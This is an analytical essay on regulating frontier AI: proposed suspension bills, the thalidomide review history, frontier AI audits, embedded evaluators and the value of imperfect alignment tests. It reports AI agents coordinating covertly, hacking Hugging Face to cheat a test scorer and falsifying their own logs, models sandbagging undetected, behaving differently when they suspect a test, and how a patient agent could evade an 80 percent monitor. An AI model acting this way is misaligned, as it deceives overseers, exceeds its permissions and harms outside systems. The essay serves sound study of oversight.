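| FRONTIER Act | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model first and defend the order afterwards |
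| Anthropic's draft | The model presents a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage | The Commerce Department, which must persuade a federal court first |

None of these is approval regulation, because a developer can release a model without convincing anyone it is safe. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closest. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy an advanced system unless they took part and handed over what the department asked for, which could include the model's weights. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. But the bill doesn't require a model to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model even if its test results were alarming.

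The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the government but lets it act quickly. A suspension takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. Except on constitutional claims, courts cannot intervene until the Secretary issues a final order, and they can overturn that order only on limited grounds, such as that it is arbitrary. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts.

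The finding is the harder requirement to meet. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight or escape from the control of the developer or user. To be imminent, the risk must be present or impending. A Secretary who could say only that nobody knows whether a model is aligned would not meet this test. The bill would also forbid any other federal action, including by the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop officials from using laws made for other purposes, but it would also remove their alternatives if the finding were too hard to make.

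Anthropic's draft has similar thresholds. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) lists a biological weapon, a cyberattack, and a model evading its developer's controls as the dangers that count. The main difference is the court's role. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or to outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

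The Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models away from the public in June. A serious argument for Anthropic's leaked draft bill is that a court would protect developers from an official who acted out of spite or for political reasons. But a judge who must be persuaded before a model can be stopped is poorly placed to deal with an alignment problem, because the evidence is likely to be incomplete until the harm occurs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic has promised to revise the part that overrides state laws, and Hashim reports that the company suggested later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

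None of these proposals has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* entry showed the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

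### Thalidomide and the incomplete file

The best historical evidence that review can restrain developers comes from thalidomide, a sedative that an official kept off the US market before anyone had shown that it caused birth defects.

In 1937 a company in Tennessee sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Federal law did not require companies to test a medicine before selling it. Officials could seize the stock only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

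Under this law, the company could still normally start selling if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised no objection within 60 days. But if officials found the application incomplete, the company had to send more material, and the 60 days began again.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States as Kevadon. The German company Grünenthal had been selling the drug since 1957. People in many countries took it to help with sleep, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. As a graduate student she had helped identify the poison in the 1937 elixir.

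Kelsey and her colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, thought the evidence was poor. The long-term toxicity studies were too short, Merrell knew little about how the body absorbed the drug, and many of the doctors' reports read like testimonials. In November Kelsey told the company that its application was incomplete. Merrell sent more material, and she found that insufficient too. Its representatives telephoned, visited and complained to her superiors, making about 50 contacts in all.

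In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed numbness and other nerve symptoms after taking thalidomide for months. She asked Merrell about it and came to suspect that the company had known of the problem without telling her. She also reasoned that a drug which damaged an adult's nerves might harm a foetus, and asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy, but Merrell could not supply enough.

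That November the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to the many babies being born with shortened or missing limbs, and Grünenthal withdrew it within days. Merrell gave up its American application in March 1962. The drug had harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom died in infancy. The FDA counted 17 affected children in the United States.

Some of those 17 cases exposed a gap in the law. Companies could hand out unapproved drugs for research, and Merrell had supplied about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave them to some 20,000 patients. An AI law that covers only public release leaves a similar gap, because a developer may already be using the model internally or sharing it with partners. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend development and internal use as well.

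Kelsey had no reliable test for the harm thalidomide caused, and she was not looking for that harm when she first objected. She needed only the authority to call the evidence inadequate and the support of her superiors. Her example answers part of Soares's doubt, because she resisted a determined company for 14 months without being able to say what was wrong with its product.

### How far the comparison holds

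Canada also reviewed new drugs before sale. Its officials cleared Merrell's thalidomide in November 1960, the month Kelsey first told the company that its American application was incomplete. The drug was sold in Canada from April 1961 until March 1962, months after its withdrawal in Germany, and it harmed more than 100 Canadian children. So a power to withhold approval protects people only if the person holding it is willing to use it. Historians remember Kelsey partly because she was unusual, and a single success is weak evidence of how often reviewers behave as she did.

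Kelsey's delay also worked because people in other countries were already taking the drug, and the reports of nerve damage and birth defects came from there. If every country had waited, she would have had to rely on better tests or small trials. AI companies often release a model in many countries at once, so a reviewer would have to learn from limited releases, the developer's own use, or earlier models. These may be enough to reveal common faults, but they are less likely to expose a model that, like Soares's would-be dictator, behaves well until it has power.

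Carpenter and Ezell identify further differences, but some features of AI do suit approval regulation. Training a frontier model is so expensive that few companies may be able to do it, and it uses so much computing power that data-centre operators could probably detect it. A regulator could therefore find most of the companies it needed to watch, although some might move to countries with weaker rules.

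Drug-style approval does not suit AI in other respects. Models, unlike drugs, keep changing, so it is unclear when a new product begins. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by normally extending a suspension order to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. Theft is also a greater danger, because a thief who copies an unreleased model can run it, whereas an unapproved drug is usually unlikely to be taken and put to another use.

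The most important difference, which Lyons also stressed, is that drug reviewers usually know which harms to look for. Researchers have studied liver damage from medicines for decades, and they can define it, count it and estimate its probability. They cannot do this for AI catastrophes that have never happened. Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial testing of AI to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Kelsey could draw on established science to judge that Merrell's toxicity studies were too short. An AI reviewer who calls an alignment file incomplete has much less science to draw on, so a developer could more easily dismiss the objection as arbitrary.

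Approval systems also depend on enforcement. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing similar exists for AI. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think the conditions for effective approval regulation may not exist yet, although those conditions could develop as they did for drugs over most of a century.

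The caution that stopped thalidomide also delays good drugs. After Congress tightened the law in 1962, critics complained that Americans were waiting years for medicines that Europeans already had. In 1981 the FDA approved the first beta-blocker for preventing deaths after a heart attack, and expected it to save thousands of lives a year. European doctors had been prescribing beta-blockers for years. Officials have an incentive to be too cautious because everyone can see the victims of a bad approval, while the families of people who die waiting seldom know that a delayed drug might have helped. Holding back a frontier AI model because its alignment is uncertain could cause similar hidden losses, since the model may be well aligned and might have sped up medical research or helped defenders repair software.

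In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, and later for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Doctors, pharmacists and patients had to register, and women who could become pregnant had to take pregnancy tests and use contraception. Officials could write these conditions because they knew what the drug did to a foetus. In 1960 Kelsey had only a poor application to go on, so the best she could do was make the company wait.

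## The case for reviewing what can already be checked

Kelsey mostly had to judge thalidomide from the papers that Merrell sent her. Many people who work on AI oversight would rather send reviewers into AI companies to look for themselves. They accept that nobody can certify a model as aligned, and would instead have reviewers check which dangerous tasks a model can perform, how well the company guards it against theft, whether anyone is watching the AI agents the company uses internally, what has gone wrong before, and whether the company does what it says.

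An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows why such checks might matter. The company was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, and had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 helped break into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the misconduct usually began with agents whose tasks were impossible because of a flaw in the test. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could cheat it. Agents took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

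Their willingness to do so is an alignment problem, but part of the failure was a more ordinary gap in monitoring. OpenAI has software that reads its agents' written reasoning and flags misbehaviour. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) points out that this software was not running on the tests involved, although OpenAI has put the unmonitored share of its internal traffic at under 0.1 percent. An inspector who asked for a list of unmonitored agents might have found the gap beforehand, regardless of her view of the models' inclinations. Misconfigured tests at Anthropic and Meta also let models onto the internet, where they broke into other companies' systems.

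Such a review would support only a modest conclusion, for example that a company monitors every agent able to reach the internet. The review becomes security theater only if people take that conclusion to mean the model is safe, which some surely will.

### What a frontier AI audit covers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for this kind of review. It defines a frontier AI audit as one in which independent auditors, with deep access to non-public information, check a leading developer's safety and security claims, systems and practices. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. In each area, auditors would verify what the company says and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

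One argument for auditing the company as a whole is that a sound finding about one model can mislead people about everything else. A developer has many models at once, and an internal tool with wide permissions may be riskier than the famous product the auditors tested. Someone may loosen a filter or connect a new tool the week after the audit. A company can also protect its public service well while leaving the model's weights exposed on an internal server.

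Auditors who review the whole company can also find less risk than if they had reviewed the model alone. A model with worrying tendencies, such as deceiving users, may pose little risk if the company has strong controls around it. The main argument for this kind of review is that auditors can test those controls even when they can't determine what the model is inclined to do.

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which describe how confident an auditor is in a conclusion. The levels do not grade the company, so an auditor could be highly confident that its safeguards are very poor.

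| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks or a few months, mostly testing one system from outside, with some internal documents | Three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
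| 2 (moderate) | Months, with partial access to models' inner workings, internal records and staff in several departments | The company's own test results hold up when the auditor repeats them, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 (high) | Years, with full access to every model and authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, tampered hardware |
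| 4 (very high) | Permanent, with verified hardware, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The big step is between levels 2 and 3. Below level 3, an auditor can catch carelessness, honest mistakes and some cherry-picking of results, but has to assume that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. These sums are small for a company that spends billions on computing.

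Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible because they depend on tools and institutions that hardly exist. To rule out a secret training run, for example, an auditor would need a complete record of how the company used its computing power, which the company could not forge. Some companies don't keep good records even for themselves. METR reviewed four and found that they vary in how thoroughly they track their internal use. Level 3 also requires automatic monitoring of models over several years, and someone other than the company to pay the auditors. At level 4, auditors assume they face a rich and determined cheat, as arms-control inspectors do, so they need chips whose past workloads can be verified and several audit teams that share no weak point. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year if serious investment began soon,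 but they called both dates uncertain.

Better audits would not show whether a system is aligned either. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques among the things that could still go wrong at level 3. A higher level gives more confidence that the company is hiding nothing, but the company itself may not know whether its system is aligned.

The plan gives auditors a power that served Kelsey well, the power to report that a claim lacks support without having to show that it is false. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a client withholds its records.

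### Putting evaluators inside the company

Charnock and colleagues develop one way to carry out such checks. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access like an employee's. They would examine at least three things: whether the developer's monitoring catches misbehaving agents, whether security controls restrain agents that the monitoring misses, and whether the models are aligned. Monitoring and security controls are far easier to check than alignment.

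Evaluators should be able to see and use whatever the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can. That includes running tests on live systems, reading incident logs and interviewing staff. Evaluators can check these sources against each other, since an engineer may know that staff ignore a written procedure, and a log may contradict both the engineer and the procedure. The company should grant further requests unless it can give the evaluators a specific reason to refuse.

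Developers worry that evaluators could expose their trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned laptops, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. The developer's own engineers can often move directly to a rival, so evaluators bound by these terms may pose a smaller risk.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators at AI companies all the time, because a company may change its models, tools and monitoring within weeks of a review. The US nuclear regulator already keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and bank examiners are permanently stationed at the largest American banks. Inspectors who stay for years may grow too friendly with the people they inspect, so evaluators based elsewhere should review their findings. Until there are enough evaluators for this, periodic visits would do, with extra visits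 after serious incidents.

Evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether the missing material affected their conclusions. The company would then publish which recommendations it accepts and when it will act on them. Charnock and colleagues think that publishing only the fact that a review took place could create a false sense of security, a concern similar to that of the critics of review.

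Evaluators should report a serious finding to a named senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body if the response is poor. In the most serious cases, they would go to the government. Companies may refuse to host evaluators who might report them to officials, and they can do so as long as hosting is voluntary. This is probably the best reason to make embedded assessments compulsory by law.

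### The two pilots

METR ran the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. The evaluator played the part of a misbehaving agent to test the safeguards, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, including agent activity that the monitoring did not cover. Anthropic fixed one of these in less than 24 hours. METR called another "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so testers outside the company would probably have missed it.

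The exercise was small and covered only a subset of the monitoring. METR's account does not mention any test of whether people at Anthropic reviewed the alarms promptly. METR also does not describe any formal route it could have taken if Anthropic had ignored the findings. It used the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a wider study of the danger from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and let it publish without needing their approval.

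The second pilot was an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrusted AI systems, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to supply records they had noted as missing in their draft report. In all, they had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

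The visitors found that the agents divided up the work, gave each other assignments, and sometimes risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. The agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained some successful falsification, though all of it that the visitors saw was on a small scale. Logs could therefore mislead auditors who rely on them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the visitors' analysis was 91 pages long, and the report OpenAI published on the same day was 37.

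But OpenAI decided what the visitors could investigate. It set the dates, and left out earlier episodes in training and a later break-in to its own infrastructure. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs and how the behaviour arose in training. The visitors could not run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had locked away even from its own researchers. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except a description of the scope and terms, though METR said nothing missing was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

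Three people also could not read all the material, since many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words). They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI. The agents made errors that the visitors took some time to notice. Agents running the same model had also taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that its AI analysts had lied.

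METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that it relies on good relations with developers and that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It said that this had influenced judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. METR's account supports Alfour's complaint that evaluators depend on the companies. A legal right of entry would remove some of this pressure, because METR would not need an invitation to the next investigation.

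### What developers have agreed to since

Both companies have gone further since the pilots. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and again found several new weaknesses. OpenAI had already extended its monitoring rules after the Hugging Face attack. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its results.

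METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), one of the first products of this access, shows how little outsiders may get to see. Evaluators studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let them state their main conclusions about risk freely, but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason. METR was able to tell readers that much of the evidence had been redacted, but they still have to take METR's word for what it showed.

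OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. One assessor, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The restriction on publishing weakens one of the main advantages of working inside OpenAI, which is learning from employees things that aren't in the documents.

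### Safety cases that do not depend on alignment

Much of an audit would consist of checking the developer's own argument that its system is safe. A safety case sets out this argument in a structured form, with evidence for each step. Engineers have long written safety cases for dangerous installations, and a level 2 auditor would verify most or all of the steps in an AI company's version. Because the developer has to make its reasoning explicit, the reviewer only has to find any weak steps.

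Two kinds of argument for a model's safety don't depend on whether it is aligned. The first is that the model is unable to cause a particular harm. A model that can't find flaws in software can't break into a hospital's network, however misaligned it is. The evidence for this kind of argument is a capability evaluation in which testers try hard to produce the dangerous behaviour but fail.

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities stops working as models improve. GPT-6 Astra's results on the AI Security Institute's simulated network showed that it can attack networks of that kind. Poor results are also becoming harder to trust. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that Astra, when prompted, can deliberately underperform on tests without being caught by monitors designed to detect this. A reviewer who reads a low score as inability must therefore assume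 that the model was trying, which is partly an assumption about its alignment.

The other argument is that safeguards would stop the model even if it tried to do harm. A company may confine its agents to closed environments, give them only the permissions a task needs, and use other AI systems to watch them. Evaluators test these safeguards by acting as a model that is trying to do harm, as METR did at Anthropic, so they don't need to judge the model's real inclinations.

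Safeguards also weaken as models improve. Tests use a person or an existing model as the attacker, and a later model may be better at attacking than either. Monitoring works best when the monitor can read an agent's reasoning. METR found that access to this reasoning raised the average share of misbehaviour caught from 52 to 80 percent. But Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without writing its reasoning down, and better at controlling the reasoning it does write.

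Even an 80 percent catch rate may offer less protection than it seems to. If each attempt has an independent 80 percent chance of detection, an agent that misbehaves five times has about one chance in 3,000 of escaping notice throughout, while an agent that waits and acts once has one chance in five. The more patient and capable the model, the more the company depends on barriers that prevent the act, because reviewing the logs afterwards may be too late.

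When neither argument holds, the developer has to claim that the model would not do harm although it could. Apollo's work at OpenAI already includes claims of this kind alongside claims about safeguards and the record. Of the four claims it will assess, one is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion, and another is that no model has attempted subversion during internal use. The other two are that training did not reward subversion and that strong tests do not bring it out, and both raise the difficulty of judging a model's alignment.

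How long the easier arguments will hold depends on the harm. For some kinds of hacking, they already no longer hold, or barely do. They may hold longer for harms that require a laboratory or a factory, because a model would need people or machines to act for it.

### What the law already requires

Several governments now require some of these checks, though their rules differ a great deal in how much an outsider gets to see.

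| Rule | What large developers must do | Who checks from outside |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months | No compulsory auditor |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols and report serious incidents | No compulsory auditor |
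| The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Evaluate models for serious risks, if they have signed the code | Qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards | An independent auditor every year |

The California and New York laws rely on disclosure. Officials and the public learn what a company says about itself, and can hold it accountable if a whistleblower or an accident reveals that a statement was false. California's rule on internal use is unusual because it covers models that the company has not released. The Hugging Face attack came from models still in internal testing, so a review of finished products would have missed them.

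The European code adds an outside reviewer, but mainly to evaluate the model. It also exempts a developer that has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. This exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies a reason not to look very hard. Companies can decline to sign the code, but the EU's AI Act still binds them, so they must show compliance in some other way.

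Illinois comes closest to what Brundage and colleagues propose, because an auditor examines the developer's compliance each year. But the developer hires the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The White House accord also provides for outside auditors or evaluators, but only through a voluntary pledge.

### Marking a company against its own rules

The main objection to this kind of review is that the auditor holds a company to rules the company wrote. The Illinois audit covers compliance with the section of the law under which developers publish their safety frameworks, so how strict it is depends heavily on what each developer chose to promise. A company that promises to monitor every internal agent can fail an audit it would almost certainly have passed had it promised only "appropriate" monitoring. Financial auditors, by contrast, compare a company's books with accounting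 rules that someone else wrote.

Brundage and colleagues anticipate part of this. The auditors they propose would also apply the law and industry best practice, and would choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees auditors of American public companies. But much of the best practice is still unwritten, and where it is missing, the auditor has little to judge the company by except the company's own policy.

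Still, holding a company to its own rules is useful, because otherwise the company decides whether it has broken them. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning that AI is dangerously accelerating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Although Anthropic had written the rule and allowed the review, METR's conclusion was less favorable than the company might have liked.

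The objection is stronger when applied to companies' future commitments. If auditors enforce precise commitments and let vague ones pass, a developer's lawyers will recommend vague ones, and the most careful company will run the greatest risk of a bad report. Publishing the frameworks discourages this a little, since customers and journalists can compare them. A law could do more by setting minimum terms, such as monitoring for every agent that can reach the internet and a deadline for reviewing serious alarms. Officials could write those terms now, because an auditor can count unmonitored agents and late reviews without knowing whether the agents are aligned.

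## What a weak test is worth: a worked calculation

Alignment tests are much less conclusive than a count of unmonitored agents, but they give reviewers some information. Whether a government should act on that information depends on how informative the test is, what happens to a model by default, and how people react when a model passes. Critics and defenders of review disagree about all three. A small calculation shows how these factors interact, using made-up numbers because nobody knows the real ones.

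### What a pass tells the reviewer

Suppose a model is dangerously misaligned with probability p = 0.2. The test flags a misaligned model with probability s = 0.3, and wrongly flags an aligned one with probability f = 0.1. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are misaligned, and the test flags 60 of them and passes 140. It also flags 80 of the 800 aligned models and passes 720. So 140 of the 860 models that pass are misaligned, or about 16 percent. In symbols:

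P(misaligned | pass) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)] = 0.14 / 0.86 ≈ 0.16

A pass therefore lowers the reviewer's estimate only from 20 percent to 16 percent. A flag raises it to about 43 percent, because 60 of the 140 flagged models are misaligned, but the developer of a flagged model could still correctly say that it was probably aligned.

The test can also be measured by how much a pass changes the odds of misalignment. A pass multiplies them by (1 − s) / (1 − f), which here is 0.78, whereas a multiplier of 1 would be no evidence at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the same ratio for a benchmark of 520 harmful requests, used to distinguish a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests from one that does so once in 2,000. If the model gives no harmful answers, that multiplies the odds that it is the worse one by 0.77,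 so the made-up test is about as weak as a real benchmark is for rare harms. For harms ten times as common, the same clean result would divide the odds by almost 14.

Suppose that misaligned models learn to hide their misalignment from the test, so that s falls to 0.05. The test then passes 190 of the 200 misaligned models. A model that passes has about a 21 percent chance of being misaligned, up from 20 percent before the test, while a flagged model has only an 11 percent chance. A reviewer who knew this could treat a flag as the better result, but a reviewer who didn't would be reassured by a pass even though it makes misalignment slightly more likely.

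Models that recognise a test can change both s and f. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of hazardous episodes when its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 percent otherwise. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may also behave worse in a test because it realises that nothing real is at stake. If aligned models do this, f rises. The value of s also differs between misaligned models. *AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) planted hidden behaviours in 56 models, and the auditors' success varied greatly with the training method used to plant them.

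*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the value of a test depends on whether a model can recognise it. The paper considers a coding assistant with a 50 percent chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code in a random 1 percent of tasks, and an aligned one never did, passing 1,000 tests would cut the chance of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant could tell tests from real work, it would behave perfectly in all 1,000 tests, and the chance would stay at 50 percent.

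In a third version, the assistant plans its misbehaviour but cannot tell when it is being tested. Its best strategy is to write insecure code about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37 percent chance of passing, and if it passes, it would plant about ten flaws in 10,000 real tasks. Here the test catches most misaligned assistants and leads the rest to misbehave less. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) prove a more general result in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*. If an overseer commits to a testing scheme and can keep the AI from knowing which tasks are real, the overseer can make either effect as strong as desired by adding tests.

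### When the test is the best policy

To choose a policy, the reviewer also has to compare the benefit of releasing an aligned model with the harm of releasing a misaligned one. Let the benefit be 1 and the harm H, so that H = 3 means a misaligned model does three times as much harm as an aligned one does good. Refusing a model is worth 0. The average payoff per model is then:

- 0.8 − 0.2H for releasing every model
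- 0.72 − 0.14H for releasing only those that pass
- 0 for refusing every model

| Harm from a misaligned model (H) | Release all | Release those that pass | Refuse all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.60** | 0.58 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | **0.30** | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | **0.16** | 0 |
| 6 | −0.40 | −0.12 | **0** |

Following the test is the best policy only when H is between about 1.3 and 5.1. Among models that pass, there are about 5.1 aligned ones for each misaligned one, so releasing them does more good than harm as long as H is below 5.1. Among flagged models the ratio is only about 1.3 to one, so releasing them does more good than harm only if H is below 1.3. The best policy is therefore to release every model if H is below 1.3 and none if it is above 5.1.

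Doctors face the same problem when they have an imperfect test for a disease. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen et al., 2023) describes a method that sets two thresholds for the probability that a patient is ill. The doctor should send the patient home if the probability is below the lower threshold and start treatment if it is above the upper one. The test result can change what she should do only if the probability is between the two. Researchers have calculated that treating tuberculosis without a further test becomes worthwhile at a probability of about 2 to 3 percent, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20 to 50 percent. One explanation is that doctors mind causing harm more than failing to prevent it. If doctors' thresholds differ this much from calculated ones for a well-studied disease, officials are unlikely to agree on H.

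Much of the disagreement between Soares and Lyons is about the size of H, which Soares would put far above 5.1 and Lyons much lower. Neither has to believe that the tests are worthless. At H = 100, a test with the same rate of false alarms would have to catch more than 96 percent of misaligned models for releasing the models that pass to be better than refusing them all.

The test helps most at H = 4, where releasing everything and refusing everything are equally good, but even there it helps only modestly. Following the test gains 0.16 over either policy, while a perfect test would gain 0.8. The weak test therefore provides a fifth of the perfect test's gain, a fraction equal to s − f.

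A review's value also depends on the default it replaces. At H = 6, following the test is worse than refusing everything but much better than releasing everything, so a country that releases by default would gain from the test. At H = 1, a country that refuses by default would gain even more, because the test would let most models through. When a reviewer reaches no verdict, the payoff is that of the default. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions a voluntary evaluation in which this happened. The outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

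### A test that cannot tell the difference

Suppose instead that s and f are both 0.1. The test now blocks a tenth of all models, aligned or not, and following it gives a payoff of 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.2H). If releasing every model would do more good than harm, the review loses a tenth of the net benefit. Otherwise, it prevents a tenth of the net harm, but refusing every model would prevent all of it. At H = 6, for example, the review improves the payoff from −0.40 to −0.36, while refusing every model improves it to 0.

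The same holds whenever s and f are equal, so a test that flags aligned models as often as misaligned ones never beats the better of the two defaults, however many misaligned models it catches. Kaur makes this point about attacks on a model's safeguards. If an attack succeeds 90 percent of the time against safe and unsafe models alike, the tester learns nothing from the result about which kind of model they have.

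An uninformative review can therefore help only by restricting releases, and only where release is harmful on balance. Anyone who defends it on that ground has to explain why the government shouldn't refuse every model. One reasonable answer is that a legislature might pass a review but not a ban. Another is that a real review does more than block models at random, because it makes developers wait and answer questions, as Merrell had to.

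### False assurance

There is a well-known argument that a free test can't do any harm. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the version that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, and traces the idea back to Hosiasson and Frank Ramsey decades earlier. A rational person who looks at free evidence can still do whatever she would have done without it, so on average she expects to do at least as well, and she expects to do better only if some result would change her choice. (The table may seem to contradict this, since following the test at H = 1 is slightly worse than releasing everything. But a rational reviewer would ignore the test at H = 1.)

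The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* examines the assumptions the argument needs, including that the person goes on to choose rationally and that learning the result doesn't change what the options are worth. Looking up the villain of a crime novel breaks the second assumption, because the book is less fun to read afterwards.

A published approval can also break it. The value of releasing a model depends partly on customers, other companies and officials, who may become less careful when they hear that it passed, even if the reviewer understands how little a pass means. Suppose H = 3 and people take precautions with every new model, such as restricting its access to their systems, that cut the harm from a misaligned model by 40 percent.

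| Policy | Average payoff per model |
|---|---|
| Release all, with precautions | 0.44 |
| Release those that pass, and precautions continue | 0.47 |
| Release those that pass, and a pass ends the precautions | 0.30 |

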